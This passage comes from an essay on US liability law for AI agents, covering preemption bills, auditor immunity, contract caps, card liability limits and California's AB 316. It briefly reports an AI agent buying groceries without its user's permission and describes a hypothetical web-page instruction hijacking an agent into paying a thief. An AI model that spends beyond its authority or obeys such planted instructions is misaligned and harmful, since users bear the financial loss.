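In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were three days, for example, a state could require a report within one day but could not allow a week. States would still have a disability, but it would cover only weakening the federal protection. Somebody would have to decide which law is more protective, which is easy for deadlines but much harder for two different kinds of audit.

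Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill for the U.S. Congress also has a section on pre-emption, along with provisions on copyright, labelling AI content and other subjects. Congress has not enacted either proposal. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act's supporters are rewriting it for the Democratic House that takes over in January.

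The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without a statute. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the President nor the commission can pre-empt state law.

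The group is right that an executive order cannot by itself take away a state's power to legislate. Withholding funds makes using that power more expensive but doesn't remove it. In a lawsuit, a court could find that the Constitution or an existing statute had already limited the power. Pressure can still lead a state to change its law without such a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

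### Auditors who cannot be sued

The broadest immunity in the FRONTIER Act belongs to auditors. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors to check how well they control catastrophic risks. If a model later caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the auditor that had assessed it only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the auditor's documents until a judge had considered a motion to dismiss.

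The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law on emergency medicines and vaccines. Under that definition, the auditor must have acted for a wrongful purpose, without justification, and despite an obvious and very serious risk. An auditor that carelessly approved a dangerous model would owe nothing. It would also owe nothing, even if it had lied, if the model destroyed $1 billion of property without seriously hurting anyone.

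Some protection makes sense because no small auditing firm could pay for a catastrophe or easily buy insurance against one. Victims could still sue the developer, which would not share the immunity, and the auditor could lose its licence. But developers would choose and pay their auditors, which would give auditors a reason to be lenient. Congress could make careless auditors liable for up to, say, ten times their fee, which would encourage care without bankrupting them after every disaster.

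### What a deployer's contract can and cannot do

Deployers mostly have to protect themselves by contract. A *disclaimer* states what the deployer does not promise, such as that the agent will stay within a budget. A *liability cap* limits the damages the deployer will pay. An *indemnity* requires another party to reimburse the deployer.

Suppose the heating agent costs $10 a month, and its terms cap the company's liability at a year's fees. If the burst pipe also did $3,000 of damage to the homeowner's own floor, the homeowner might recover only $120. Courts often refuse to enforce a cap when the company was grossly negligent or caused the harm deliberately. The AI LEAD Act would restrict unreasonable limits on liability, and the AI AGENT Act would make some duties impossible to waive.

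The $8,000 cap does not limit the downstairs neighbour's claim against the company. Parties to a contract exercise powers over their own legal positions. Neither the homeowner nor the company has a power over the neighbour's claim, so the neighbour has an immunity against anything they agree to.

There are a few exceptions. Someone who sues as the intended beneficiary of a contract normally has to accept its limits, and in some states a person's waiver also binds relatives who sue over that person's death. A contract can also be useful evidence. If the developer told the heating company in its terms to set a minimum temperature, the developer could cite this to show that it had been careful.

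An indemnity doesn't affect the neighbour's claim either. Suppose the developer has to pay the neighbour $8,000, and the heating company has promised to reimburse the developer but has only $3,000 left. The neighbour receives the full $8,000, and the developer loses $5,000.

Indemnities are more dangerous for users because some consumer terms make the customer reimburse the company for claims arising from use of the product. If a court enforced such a clause, the homeowner might have to cover the neighbour's $8,000 while recovering no more than $120 from the company.

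### When the user's own agent overspends

American law limits what people lose when somebody else uses their payment cards. The limit for a credit card is $50. For a lost or stolen debit card, it is $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of discovering that the card is missing, and usually $500 after that. A customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more. These limits are immunities against the bank, which has no power to make the customer bear a larger loss.

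They cover only unauthorised payments, however, and the $540 room probably doesn't qualify. A debit payment is not unauthorised if the customer gave the card details to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting payments from that person. The official commentary applies this rule to a relative or co-worker who spends more than the customer allowed. If the deployer made the payment, the rule applies because the user had given it the card. If the software was only a tool, the user made the payment, so the limit doesn't help the user in that case either.

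The result is similar for credit cards, because a payment is authorised if the person using the card had apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot a fuel card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held that the $50 limit on the cardholder's liability did not apply. A user who gives a booking agent a card and a ceiling of $300 a night is in much the same position as the company. A user who stays in the room has an even weaker case, because a payment that benefits the cardholder does not count as unauthorised.

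A small loss may not reach the limit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how, in February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account, which contained his payment details. Even if a court had called the purchase unauthorised, a $50 limit would have left him with the whole loss. Payment limits also don't cover promises, so they would not have released Sebastian Heyneman from the 24,000-franc sponsorship that Yao describes.

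Users have a better argument when a criminal takes over the agent. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes the agent send money to a thief, the user never gave the thief access to the account, much as when someone pays with stolen card details. The bank could answer that the user chose to trust the software that made the payment. The user would therefore be safer with a card limited to $900, the total for three nights at $300.

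### California's AB 316

California has barred a defence that AI companies might have used to avoid liability. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In the heating case, the company could not escape liability by saying that the agent had turned off the heating on its own initiative. The homeowner could not say so either, since the statute also covers people who use AI. But as Baker McKenzie explains, the law keeps other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The company could still argue that:

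- the pipe was so old that it would have burst anyway;
- nobody could have expected such cold weather;
- the homeowner had switched off a frost alarm, and should pay part of the damages.

AB 316 does not create a duty. The neighbour still has to show that somebody was careless or that the product was defective, and a company that took reasonable care still wins. The defendant cannot defeat the claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, which in Hohfeld's scheme is a disability. The plaintiff has the matching immunity, but only if there is a claim to protect.

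Barring a company from arguing that "the agent acted on its own" may have only a modest practical effect, because the company can often still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, which is a permitted argument about foreseeability. Judges can stop defendants from using this argument to revive the barred one by requiring only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

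The FRONTIER Act would probably not override AB 316, because AB 316 governs what defendants may plead and doesn't require anyone to disclose, audit or report anything.

### Earlier shields for vaccines and nuclear power

Vaccines provide the best evidence that liability can drive useful products off the market. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), people filed nine product liability suits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981. By the mid-1980s, they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

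Congress responded in 1986 by giving vaccine manufacturers partial immunity and creating a compensation fund. A small tax on each dose finances the fund, which has paid out more than $5 billion. Injured people can claim from it without proving that a manufacturer was at fault. In return, they lost most of their right to sue, and in *Bruesewitz* the court held that the law bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

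Immunity does not seem to have stopped vaccine manufacturers from improving their products. In the 1990s they replaced the old whooping cough vaccine with one that caused fewer reactions. But vaccines need a federal licence, which regulators can withdraw. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that, without lawsuits over design, nobody would make manufacturers keep up with advances in science. Her objection has more force for AI developers, which don't need a comparable licence to release a model.

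The United States has capped nuclear operators' liability for accidents since 1957. Each operator must buy about $500 million of insurance for a site, and after a larger accident all of them would contribute to a shared fund, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. They owe nothing above that. In the most serious accidents they give up most of their defences, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. No American accident has come close to the limit, so nobody knows whether the fund would be large enough.

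Haykel calls conditional immunity a "carrot", ordinary liability a "stick" and no-fault compensation a "net", and suggests combining them. The vaccine and nuclear laws both combine conditional immunity with no-fault compensation, but neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 has a compensation fund. A fund must also work in practice. The FRONTIER Act borrows its definition of misconduct from a 2005 law that has its own fund. By 2025, that fund had received more than 13,000 claims over Covid vaccines and treatments and had paid only a few dozen.

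A better argument for the RISE Act is that it would encourage disclosure. A developer that writes down its model's faults gives future claimants evidence, so it has a reason to write as little as possible. Immunity removes that reason. But the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about risks and fine those that refused, without protecting them from victims' lawsuits. The RISE Act's standard for model cards also depends partly on what industry peers publish, so if every developer published a vague one, a vague one might be enough.

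But immunity gives developers less reason to be careful. Suppose a check that costs a developer $1 million a year would prevent $5 million of losses to professionals' clients. A developer that had to pay for those losses would add the check. An immune developer saves $1 million a year by leaving it out, as long as doing so is not reckless. Professionals and their insurers might then pay for a safer product, and a large hospital could probably negotiate one. A lawyer who works alone has less bargaining power, and the passer-by under the balcony has none.

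The RISE Act is easier to defend than SB 3444 because a professional stands between the developer and the client and can often pay for mistakes. Under SB 3444, the victims of a catastrophe have nobody in that position. A smaller reward than immunity might produce the same disclosures under both bills. For example, courts could presume that a developer was careful if it published its model's known faults and kept the list up to date, and let the injured person prove otherwise.
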